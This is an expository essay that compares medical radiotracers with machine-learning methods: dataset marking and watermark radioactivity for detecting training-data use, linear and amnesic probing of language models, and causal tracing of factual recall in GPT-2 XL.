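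A small dose can also have a large effect if the system amplifies it. In *First exploration of the on-treatment changes in tumor and organ uptake*, Pouw, Hashemi and colleagues (2024) scanned lung cancer patients using durvalumab labelled with radioactive zirconium. Durvalumab is an antibody drug that releases a brake on the immune system. In one group, each injection contained 22.5 mg, or 1.5 percent of the therapeutic dose. A patient who received three such injections over six weeks developed an underactive thyroid, with antibodies against a thyroid enzyme, and needed hormone replacement. Pouw and colleagues think the most likely cause is immune-related inflammation of the thyroid. The tracer's role is plausible but unproven, because this was a single patient who was also having chemotherapy and radiotherapy.

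If they are right, the rise in tracer uptake in this patient's thyroid from each scan to the next was a side effect of the scans themselves. Without the blood tests, a reader might have attributed it to the cancer treatment that the study set out to examine.

Only about 0.15 mg of the antibody carried the label. The researchers added the rest unlabelled because, in an earlier trial that used 2 mg in total, the body cleared the antibody so fast that less than 5 percent of the injected activity per litre remained in the plasma after 72 hours, too little to measure tumour uptake reliably. The 2 mg dose still showed 88 percent of the known lesions at the first scan, compared with 69 percent for 22.5 mg. For repeated measurements, Pouw and colleagues instead recommend a tracer that is biologically inert and moves quickly through the body.

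## Radioactive data: marked images followed through training

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive Data*, borrowed the idea of a tracer to find out whether a neural network had been trained on a particular collection of images. They changed the images slightly so that a network trained on them would carry a mark that the images' owner could later detect.

The name refers to medicine. Facebook AI's *Using ‘radioactive data’ to detect if a dataset was used for training* compares its marks to radioactive markers and gives barium sulphate as the example. But barium sulphate is a contrast agent and is not radioactive. Patients swallow it in bulk, and it shows up because it absorbs X-rays. The method is closer to a tracer than that example suggests, because the marks are small.

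### Marking the images

An image classifier's feature extractor turns an image x into a feature vector φ(x). Its final layer holds one weight vector w for each class, such as "wolf", and computes that class's score, w·φ(x). The classifier outputs the class with the highest score.

For each class, the researchers draw a random unit vector u, which they call the carrier. In the simplest version, they add αu directly to the features φ(x) of the marked images in that class, where α sets the strength of the mark. Training builds w partly from the features of the class's images, so w gains a component along u.

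In practice the researchers can change only pixels. They use the gradients of an existing network to find small pixel changes that move the features along u but otherwise barely change them. No colour value may change by more than 10 levels out of 255, and the typical change is about 2 levels, which the eye doesn't notice. The images keep their correct labels, so a marked picture of a wolf is still labelled "wolf".

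The mark therefore enters through the ordinary input. People train on the marked images just as they would on the originals, whereas an activation patch changes the network in the middle of a run.

### The alignment test

To look for the mark, the researchers measure the cosine of the angle between the carrier and the trained weight vector:

cos(u, w) = u·w ÷ (length of u × length of w)

The researchers drew u at random, so if the network never saw marked images, u is unrelated to w. Two unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

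ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 features, so the cosine in an unmarked network has a standard deviation of 0.044. A cosine of 0.2 is about 4.5 standard deviations above zero. The chance of an unmarked network producing a cosine at least that high, the p-value, is about 2.5 in a million.

Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, each with its own carrier. The researchers combine the 1,000 p-values into one, which makes the test much more sensitive. The average of 1,000 independent cosines would have a standard deviation of only 0.0014, so an average of 0.01 would be seven standard deviations from zero.

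This p-value requires no theory of how networks learn, because the researchers create the independence it relies on by drawing u at random. De Hevesy, by contrast, had to check by experiment that radium D and lead behaved alike. As a check, the researchers tested two public networks that had not been trained on marked images and got nonsignificant p-values of 0.15 and 0.51.

A network trained from scratch develops its own features, which need not line up with those of the network that made the marks. The researchers therefore run the same unmarked images through both and fit a matrix M so that

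φ_new(x) ≈ M φ_marking(x)

If the rows of the matrix W are the new network's weight vectors, the network's scores are Wφ_new(x) ≈ WMφ_marking(x). The rows of WM are those weight vectors expressed in the marking network's features, so the researchers can compare them with the carriers.

### How much marked data the test needs

The table gives −log₁₀ p, so a value of 5 means a p-value of 1 in 100,000. Every case used marks made with a ResNet-18.

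| Network trained from scratch | 1% marked | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.9 | 12.6 | 48.8 | over 150 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.9 | 12.3 | 50.2 | 131.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.4 | 11.6 | 41.2 | 138.4 |
| VGG-16 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 13.0 | 33.3 |

So the mark can be detected in networks of a different design, though VGG-16 requires more marked data. It can also be detected when the marking network was trained on a different kind of image. When a network trained on ImageNet was used to mark photographs of places, 10 percent marked data gave a p-value of about 0.0005.

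The ResNet-18 row comes from training on random crops of each image, which is standard practice. With centred crops, 1 percent marked data gave a p-value of about 0.09. This is weaker evidence than the 0.03 from a method that uses no marks and tests only whether the network does suspiciously well on the images in question.

The effect on accuracy is small but not clearly zero. A ResNet-18 trained on unmarked data chose the right class for 69.6 percent of new images. Accuracy fell by 0.1 points when 1 percent of the training data was marked, and by 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5 points at 2, 5 and 10 percent. Two runs on the same data differ by about 0.1 points, so the loss at 1 percent could be chance, but the larger losses are less likely to be. Facebook AI's claim that the marks have "no impact on the classification accuracy" is too strong.

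### The mark survives because training uses it

Sablayrolles and colleagues also tried an ordinary invisible watermark, but even with it in every training image, the p-value was only about 0.001. Their explanation is that training discards whatever doesn't help classify the image. The radioactive mark stays because it correlates with the class and so helps predict the label. The classes that were hardest for the network aligned more closely with their carriers, which fits this explanation.

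The main difference from a radiotracer is that the mark has to change the network to be detected. Radium D's radiation had no effect on where the lead went, but the raised cosine that reveals marked data is itself a change in the network's weights. Marking a smaller share of the images therefore shrinks both the signal and the disturbance. In a simplified experiment that retrained only the final layer, with half the data marked, the weight vectors had a cosine of just 0.6 with those learned from unmarked images. At 1 percent the disturbance is probably harmless for most purposes, but it can't be removed without also removing the signal.

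The mark can also pass from one network to another without the images. Sablayrolles and colleagues used distillation, training a second network to imitate the outputs of a marked one. With 5 percent of the original data marked, the second network tested positive with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴. A positive test therefore shows that the marked images influenced a network, but the influence may have come through another network rather than from direct training on the images. De Hevesy's labelled lead nitrate had a similar limit, since its radioactivity followed the lead and not the nitrate.

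Although the test examines the network's weights, it doesn't explain how the network works. It shows that a weight vector has moved towards u, but u is a random direction with no meaning of its own, so the result doesn't help us work out how the network recognises a wolf or what any layer contributes. Unlike FDG, which measures what a region of the brain is doing, radioactive data reveals something about a network's history.

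### Data isotopes

Someone who posts photographs online usually can't see the weights of a network that may have learned from them. Wenger, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs*, designed marks for this situation and gave up on making them invisible. A user blends an unrelated picture into some of their own photographs:

marked pixel = α × mark + (1 − α) × original

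A face-recognition network trained on a user's marked photographs learns to associate the mark with the user's name. To test this, the user adds the mark to 250 photographs of other people and checks whether this raises the probability the network gives the user's name, perhaps from 0.01 to 0.1. The network's top answer doesn't have to change.

The test compares the marked photographs with the same photographs bearing a decoy mark that the user never published, because some marks raise a label's probability even in networks that never trained on them. Sablayrolles and colleagues had a worse version of this problem with an older marking method, whose pattern any random noise could imitate.

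Wenger and colleagues tested a network that recognises 65 public figures, 20 of whom had marks on a tenth of their photographs. The test detected every mark at α = 0.4 but none at α = 0.3. At α = 0.2 it detected none even with half the photographs marked. The false alarm rate was low in most experiments but reached 40 percent on a simple traffic-sign network.

Unlike a chemical isotope, which works as a tracer because it is so similar to the ordinary element, a data isotope works because its mark differs so much from ordinary image content that the network memorises it.

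*SERUM* (2026) reports that marks pass from one image generator to another trained on its pictures. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the detection rate ranged from 52 to 97 percent, depending on the second generator and how it was trained.

### Watermarked text

A company that runs a language model can watermark text while generating it. In one common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens select part of the vocabulary as "green", and the model raises the logits of the green tokens. Anyone with the key can count green tokens to check whether a text is watermarked.

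Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested whether a model trained on watermarked text learns the watermark. They had Llama-2 write 100,000 instructions with answers, and trained the older Llama-1 on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked examples. Then they fed watermarked text to the trained model and recorded which token it predicted at each position.

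A quarter of the vocabulary was green, so a model not trained on watermarked text should predict a green token about a quarter of the time. Over 10,000 positions, the expected count is 2,500 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 43. A count of 2,700 would be 4.6 standard deviations above the expected count, even though only 27 percent of the predictions would be green.

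The count is misleading if the model can copy green tokens from its context. Before the researchers excluded repeated sequences, a version of the test that scored newly generated text gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for a model that had not been trained on watermarked text. After the exclusion, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes another way a test can wrongly flag a model that never trained on the marked data. The WaterMax scheme generates several texts and keeps the one with the highest watermark score. The generator would have chosen the green tokens in that text anyway, so any model with similar token preferences predicts them more often than chance. The alignment test avoids this problem because u is chosen independently of the images.

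With 5 percent of the training text watermarked, Sander and colleagues got p-values below 10⁻⁵ even when they tested with text the model had not trained on. Average benchmark scores hardly changed. But the p-value does not measure how much marked text the model trained on. With the same fully watermarked data, a tenfold higher learning rate (larger steps in training) lowered it from about 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸. It also depends on how many tokens the tester scores, so it can't be converted to an amount of marked text the way de Hevesy converted radioactivity to milligrams.

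The trace also fades with further training on unmarked text. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a model whose p-value rose from 10⁻⁹⁴ to 10⁻³⁶ after such training. That is still overwhelming evidence of use, but a tester who didn't know about the later training could not correct for it.

Some newer watermarks leave each token's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. But the owner uses only one or two fixed keys, so the same preceding tokens keep favouring the same next tokens, and a model can learn this pattern. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a larger one's solutions to mathematics problems, using three watermarks of this kind. All three left detectable traces in the resulting models, which solved 75 to 80 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 75.5 percent for one trained on unmarked solutions.

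Detection is much harder when the marked text is a tiny part of a large training run. In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 10 billion tokens. When the marked documents appeared once, as about 0.005 percent of the tokens, the test could not distinguish marked models from unmarked ones. When the documents appeared 16 times, the test could distinguish them, provided the model was trained from scratch.

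They also found a key that gave high scores in models that were never trained on data marked with it. Their test ranks the real key against a million random ones, so it is valid on average over keys, but an owner who uses a single key may have picked a misleading one. They suggest trying keys beforehand on comparable models and data.

In the same experiments, methods that looked only at how well the model predicted the documents detected them almost perfectly, even when they had appeared only once in training. Those methods need more access to the model, and often comparison texts or models known not to have used the data. The advantage of a mark is that the owner knows what result to expect by chance without needing a second, unmarked model, not that it is more sensitive.

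### A mark carried by scores alone

Unlike the experiments above, *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used no marked training material. The student model wrote all its own answers to programming and mathematics problems, and a second model returned only a score for each. For answers above a minimum quality, the scorer added 5 percent of the scale if the answer had a chosen feature and subtracted 5 percent if it had the opposite one. The feature could be a style of quotation mark or a preference for one solution method over another.

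Students trained on the altered scores showed the chosen feature 6 to 65 percentage points more often than students trained on ordinary scores. In the main detection tests, the researchers identified all eight marked models and wrongly flagged none of 40 others.

The scorer changed which of the student's own habits training rewarded, and the test detected the change in those habits. No labelled answer entered the student's training, so there was nothing to follow the way a chemist follows a tracer.

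## Linear probes for grammar: reading activations without changing them

Researchers train a linear probe on copied activations, so it adds nothing to the network, whereas a mark in the training data is detectable only after it has changed the network. Many of the best-known probing experiments concern grammar because linguists had already labelled large amounts of text by hand.

### Training a part-of-speech probe

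Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. Their text came from the Penn Treebank, a collection in which every word carries one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "adjective". They ran about 40,000 sentences through ELMo and recorded the vector h that its first layer computed for each word. The probe turns this vector into one score per tag:

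scores = Ah + b

The matrix A has a row for each tag, and b is a list of 45 constants. Training adjusts A and b so that the correct tag gets a high score, while ELMo's weights stay fixed. The linear probe correctly tagged 97.2 percent of the words in sentences it did not train on.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, provided the probes do not influence the network. Copying an activation leaves it unchanged, whereas a real thermometer draws a little heat from whatever it touches. A probe stops being passive once researchers use its score to train the model or to adjust the activations during a run. According to *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), a 2018 experiment that adjusted activations this way changed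 a language model's behaviour and improved its predictions.

Physiologists needed tracers because they could not see inside a living body, but anyone who has a network's weights can inspect any part of it. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) points out that researchers can record every artificial neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise, and that the neurons stay the same between experiments.

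Repeating a run exactly takes some care. Willison (2025) relays Thinking Machines Lab's explanation that servers process requests in batches, and that batch size varies with how busy the server is and slightly affects the results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that removes this variation, with a performance overhead of about 34 percent. A copied activation is an exact record of its own run with or without this software. Exact repetition matters more when researchers compare an altered run with an unaltered one.

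### Random labels

A probe can give misleading results even if it doesn't change the network, because the probe is also trained. If it can identify the word "cat" from its vector, it can memorise that "cat" is a noun, even if the network never represented nouns as a category.

Hewitt and Liang measured this with control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with roughly the frequencies of the real tags, so that "cat" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it appeared. The network cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

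| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large nonlinear one raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang therefore preferred to compare probes to craftspeople rather than thermometers, because a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the activations it reads.

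Selectivity also reverses the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers. The first had higher accuracy, 97.2 percent to 96.6, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise from the first layer, and that this helps the probe guess their tags.

A probe that can memorise need not do so when the vectors already mark the part of speech, so a selectivity of 26.0 doesn't mean that memorisation supplied the other 71.2 points. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is quite unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its random tag never changes, so the best solution is pure memorisation. A control task therefore tests for one failing and can miss others.

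In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied the same control to 25 newer models. Probes for inflection, such as plural or past tense, had selectivities of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. Probes for a word's base form were often accurate in early layers but had selectivity near zero. This is partly expected, since finding a word's base form largely means recognising the word.

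They also added vectors to the activations to change a word's inflection, and used the probe to judge whether this had worked. The probe's output changed, but this doesn't show whether the model would have written a different word.

### A letter the network doesn't need

A network may make no use of information that a sound probe finds in its activations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested a case where they knew the information was useless. They trained a network to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. In half of the strings, they inserted a c at a random place after the first letter. The c had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could detect its presence from the network's activations with accuracy well above chance.

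They found something similar with English. They trained a network to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. A probe then read tense from the network's activations with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent for a network trained on as many sentences of mixed tense and 50 percent for guessing. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that both networks started with. When training started from random word vectors instead, the accuracies fell to 63.1 and 63.8 percent.

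An activation can carry a detail of the current input simply because no layer has removed it. The ordinary watermark in the radioactive data experiments seems to contradict this, since it left hardly any trace after training, but that experiment tested for a lasting change in the weights.

The letter c is close to an ideal label because it is detectable and irrelevant to the answer. But because it is irrelevant, following it reveals nothing about how the network reaches the answer. To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes too. This intervention raises the problems of dose that passive reading avoids.

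Later layers may never use the information that a probe decodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this among the main weaknesses of probes.

De Hevesy avoided the dilemma because the atom that emitted the radiation also took part in every reaction alongside ordinary lead. The letter c is not tied to the first letter of the string in this way, and a layer can respond to one direction in the activations while ignoring another.

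### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, accepted the need to intervene. They removed the information a probe had found and measured how much worse the network became at predicting words. If a probe's direction is w, scaled to length 1, they replace each activation h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w

so that w·h′ is zero and this probe has nothing left to read. They then train a new probe on what remains, remove its directions as well, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label.

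They tested BERT, a 2018 transformer trained to fill in hidden words. In the main experiment the words were visible, and BERT reproduced 94 percent of them before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
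| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last column is a control, because removing any directions does some harm. Only harm beyond that of removing random directions is evidence that the network uses the property. Removing coarse part of speech does much more harm than the control. In a second version of the experiment, with the target words hidden, removing it cut accuracy on determiners (words like "the") from 82 to 17 percent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34 percent. After the removal, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" where it had predicted "and", "of" and "a".

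Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing the boundary information did not harm the network's predictions. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for prediction. However, they tested only six properties, too few to rule out a correlation, and the accuracies are hard to compare because guessing alone scores 86 percent on one property and 11 percent on another. The phrase boundary result still shows that a probe can read information that the network makes no measurable use of.

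That finding applies to BERT's last layer with the words visible. With the words hidden, removing information about phrase boundaries did slightly more harm than removing random directions, and it did the most harm in the middle layers. Earlier layers may already have used this information before the probe finds it in the last layer.

### Removing too much or too little

BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six experiments and found that removing so many directions can invalidate the test. For fine-grained part of speech, their rerun of the original method removed 765 directions and left 14.6 percent of predictions correct. Removing 765 random directions left only 4.9 percent correct, so they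 could not attribute the loss to the missing grammatical information.

Mean projection is a gentler method. For each tag, it removes one direction, the difference between the average activation for that tag and the average for all the others. Fine-grained part of speech required removing 45 directions. This reduced a new probe's accuracy from 90.0 to 16.7 percent and BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1 to 65.4 percent. Removing 45 random directions left word prediction accuracy at 93.9 percent. The evidence that BERT uses part of speech is therefore stronger than in the original paper.

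Other researchers remove only the single direction that the probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that this usually removes too little. Suppose an activation holds the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy. The network's performance collapses if it uses the first copy, even though the information is still there, and doesn't change if it uses the second, even though the information may be essential.

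Jiang tested this on small networks trained either to track whether a string of zeros and ones had contained an odd or even number of ones so far, or to track a sequence of reorderings. Deleting the probe's direction removed at most 4.9 percent of the accuracy, which would normally count as evidence that the networks didn't use it. But deleting directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues did, removed 78 to 98 percent of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of network and task. Random deletions of the same size removed at most 4 percent.

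The tenth combination gave mixed results. In one run, after Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new probe did no better than chance, but the network still solved the task. Information can survive in a form that linear probes can't read, so a probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) treats the choice as a trade-off between completeness, which means removing all of the target, and selectivity, which here means leaving everything else alone. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but removes none of the target. A stronger one risks what *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls "collateral damage", which may change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the target. Tracer chemists face a similar problem when choosing a dose, but it is harder here because an intervention too weak to disturb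 anything else may also be too weak to test the hypothesis.

### Readable and used in newer models

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether probes for grammar predict how well a model handles grammar. They trained three probes on each of 32 models to recover which words in a sentence depend on which others. They also gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often it assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. Probe accuracy explained at most about 5 percent of the variation between models on this test, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Probe accuracy therefore doesn't predict which model handles grammar better, though any one of the models might still use the information its probe recovers.

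The other recent tests concern meaning rather than grammar, but they intervene on the model directly. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) found directions that stand for categories, such as the group of animals a dolphin belongs to. They first measured how often these directions identified the right category. Then they subtracted the direction for that category, added the direction for another, and checked whether the model preferred the other category. For living things, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.90 on the first test and 0.65 on the second, while Qwen3 14B scored 0.80 and 0.12.

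The information was nearly as readable in the second model, Qwen3, but changing it there had much less effect. Qwen3 may not use the information at all or, as Jiang's example suggests, it may rely on a second copy in other directions.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a probe for truth and falsehood in the model Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to them. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings.

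Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27 percent of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent. This comparison favors the shared features, because the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the answer. Still, most of the probe's top features hardly affected the answer. Removing the shared features took away only 5.7 percent of the activation's length on average, so length was a poor guide to the effect here too.

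A statistically significant probe score doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe found. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes removing directions found by probes from three models. Removing a direction with a statistically significant score of 0.632 changed nothing, and neither did removing one that scored 0.710. Removing one that scored 0.778 reduced the rate at which the model switched its answer by 4.8 percentage points. Probes with higher scores may find directions that affect the model more, but three models are too few to establish a threshold. If the models held other copies of the information, the two null results would not show that it was unused.

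### Flow and need

A defender of probes could reply that physiology has the same limit. FDG shows where the brain uses glucose during a task, but physiologists use lesions to find out which regions the task requires. Pohl et al. (2026) make a similar distinction in neuroscience between whether a brain area is sensitive to a feature, such as a face, and whether its response makes that information available to other processes. Physiologists still use PET even though a scan can't replace a lesion study, and it would be unfair to require proof of necessity from a probe.

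A probe can also detect information that doesn't show in a model's behaviour. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) records both a probe's reading and the model's yes-or-no answer from the same run, and reports that models can encode which of two things causes the other without expressing it in their answers.

A radiotracer shows more than a linear probe does. The glucose tracer FDG stays in a cell because hexokinase has acted on it, so the signal records a reaction that the tissue carried out. A probe shows only that information is present at one layer, which is closer to measuring how much glucose a tissue contains than how fast the tissue uses it. Finding the same information in a later layer of a transformer doesn't show that the network used it, because the residual stream can carry it forward whether or not any attention head or MLP has read it.

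## Causal tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL

Amnesic probing damages a network and measures how much worse it performs. Causal tracing also damages the network, but then repairs one small part and checks whether the right answer comes back. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, such as which city a building is in. GPT-2 XL is a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers.

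### Three runs of one prompt

The prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the right continuation is "Seattle". The subject of the fact is the Space Needle, whose name takes up several tokens, ending with "le".

1. In the clean run, the researchers process the prompt normally and save the residual stream vector at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the subject's embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Everything after that proceeds as usual, but the network has lost much of the information about the subject, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
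3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite the vector at one token and one layer with its value from the clean run. Later layers continue from there.

If P is the probability of the right answer, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)
indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The total effect measures the damage, and the indirect effect measures how much of that damage a single repair undoes. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where repairs work.

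### The average over a thousand facts

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, using ten noise samples for each. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. It cut the average probability of the right token from 27.0 to 8.5 percent, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

| What they restored | Where | Average gain (points) |
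|---|---|---|
| Residual stream vector, one layer | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 |

Restoring one vector in the middle of the network therefore recovered almost half of the probability lost to the noise. The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0 percent for the same restoration, which would be a gain of only 6.5 percentage points, so the size of the effect is less certain than its location.

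Repairs also worked at the end of the prompt in the late layers, as expected, because the network computes its answer from the last vector at that position. The earlier site, at the last token of the subject, was the new discovery. MLPs mattered much more there than attention, but only when the researchers restored ten layers of them together. Restoring a single MLP's output generally had a negligible effect.

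Another test pointed to the MLPs. The researchers restored a clean vector at the subject token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring one in higher layers worked about as well as before. A clean vector low in the network apparently helps only if the MLPs above it can process it. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this pattern.

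Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add what the network has learned about it. Attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt.

Individual facts can differ from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name. The layer can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL. The method pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. These are a few chosen examples, but they show that an average over many facts may not describe any one of them well.

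### Lesion and rescue

In causal tracing, researchers disrupt a network's computation and find the places where a repair brings back the answer. Despite the name, they don't use a tracer, since they don't label anything and follow it through the network. The method is similar to a rescue experiment in biology, in which researchers disable a gene, put back a working copy and check whether the lost function returns. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "rescue" for its version of the indirect effect.

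The restored vector is in one way better than any radiotracer, because it is the network's own activation rather than a substitute for it. But the noise is far too large to count as a tracer dose. Its length is about three times the usual distance between a token's embedding and the average embedding.

The noise also has to be large. When Meng and colleagues cut its standard deviation to a third of the original value, the total effect became so small that they could hardly make out the indirect effects. A smaller dose of a radiotracer gives a weaker signal from the same process, whereas causal tracing has to damage the model's prediction substantially before restoring it can show anything.

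Some researchers therefore choose the amount of noise by how much it disrupts the model's answers. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) traced facts about capital cities in several languages and checked that the noise pushed the probability of the right answer below a fixed threshold. Some languages can need more noise than others to reach that threshold. The facts appeared in similar layers in every language.

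### Noise or another landmark

Researchers can also corrupt the input by swapping the subject for a similar one. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared this method with adding noise, using 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They restored the MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at the last subject token, five layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with swapped subjects. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

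The two methods remove different information. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum leaves the network with a famous landmark in a European capital, so a repair only has to supply what distinguishes the two. Noise can also remove the information that the subject is a landmark. A higher peak with noise could therefore mean that the repair restores more information, so the peak alone doesn't show that noise distorts the result. Similarly, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a prompt about what country they lead can reveal components that distinguish the two people, but not components that only register that the answer is a country.

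Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also puts the network into states that ordinary text never produces. Their evidence comes from a different task in GPT-2 small. The prompts resemble "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads gave Mary's position 0.58 of their attention on average. After a swap that made John the right answer, they attended to John in the same way. With noise instead of a swap, they split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

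Divided attention alone is weak evidence, since a network that can't determine which name is the answer might well attend to both. Zhang and Nanda found better evidence by restoring the outputs of an earlier group of heads that direct the copying heads' attention. This recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise, so the noise had evidently disturbed something besides the information those heads carry.

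Meng and colleagues tried noise drawn to match the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and found effects that were smaller but still large enough to trace. So the early site doesn't depend on one particular kind of noise, though a random vector with realistic statistics still doesn't correspond to an actual word.

With swapped subjects, the clean and corrupted runs both process ordinary text, but the restored run still mixes activations from two different sentences.

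Two other choices affect the map. Restoring several MLPs together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects, an interaction effect that makes the location look sharper than it is. The measure of success matters as well. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects at the last subject token and divided them by those at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
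|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When noise was used to corrupt the input and the logit difference to measure the effect, the last token of the subject mattered less than the middle ones. Probability exaggerates some effects because it doesn't rise evenly with the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The claim that the last subject token is special therefore depends partly on using probability as the measure.

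### Restoring and removing

Causal tracing finds activations that are sufficient to restore an answer, which may not be the ones the network needs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a hypothetical network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit for "Prize".

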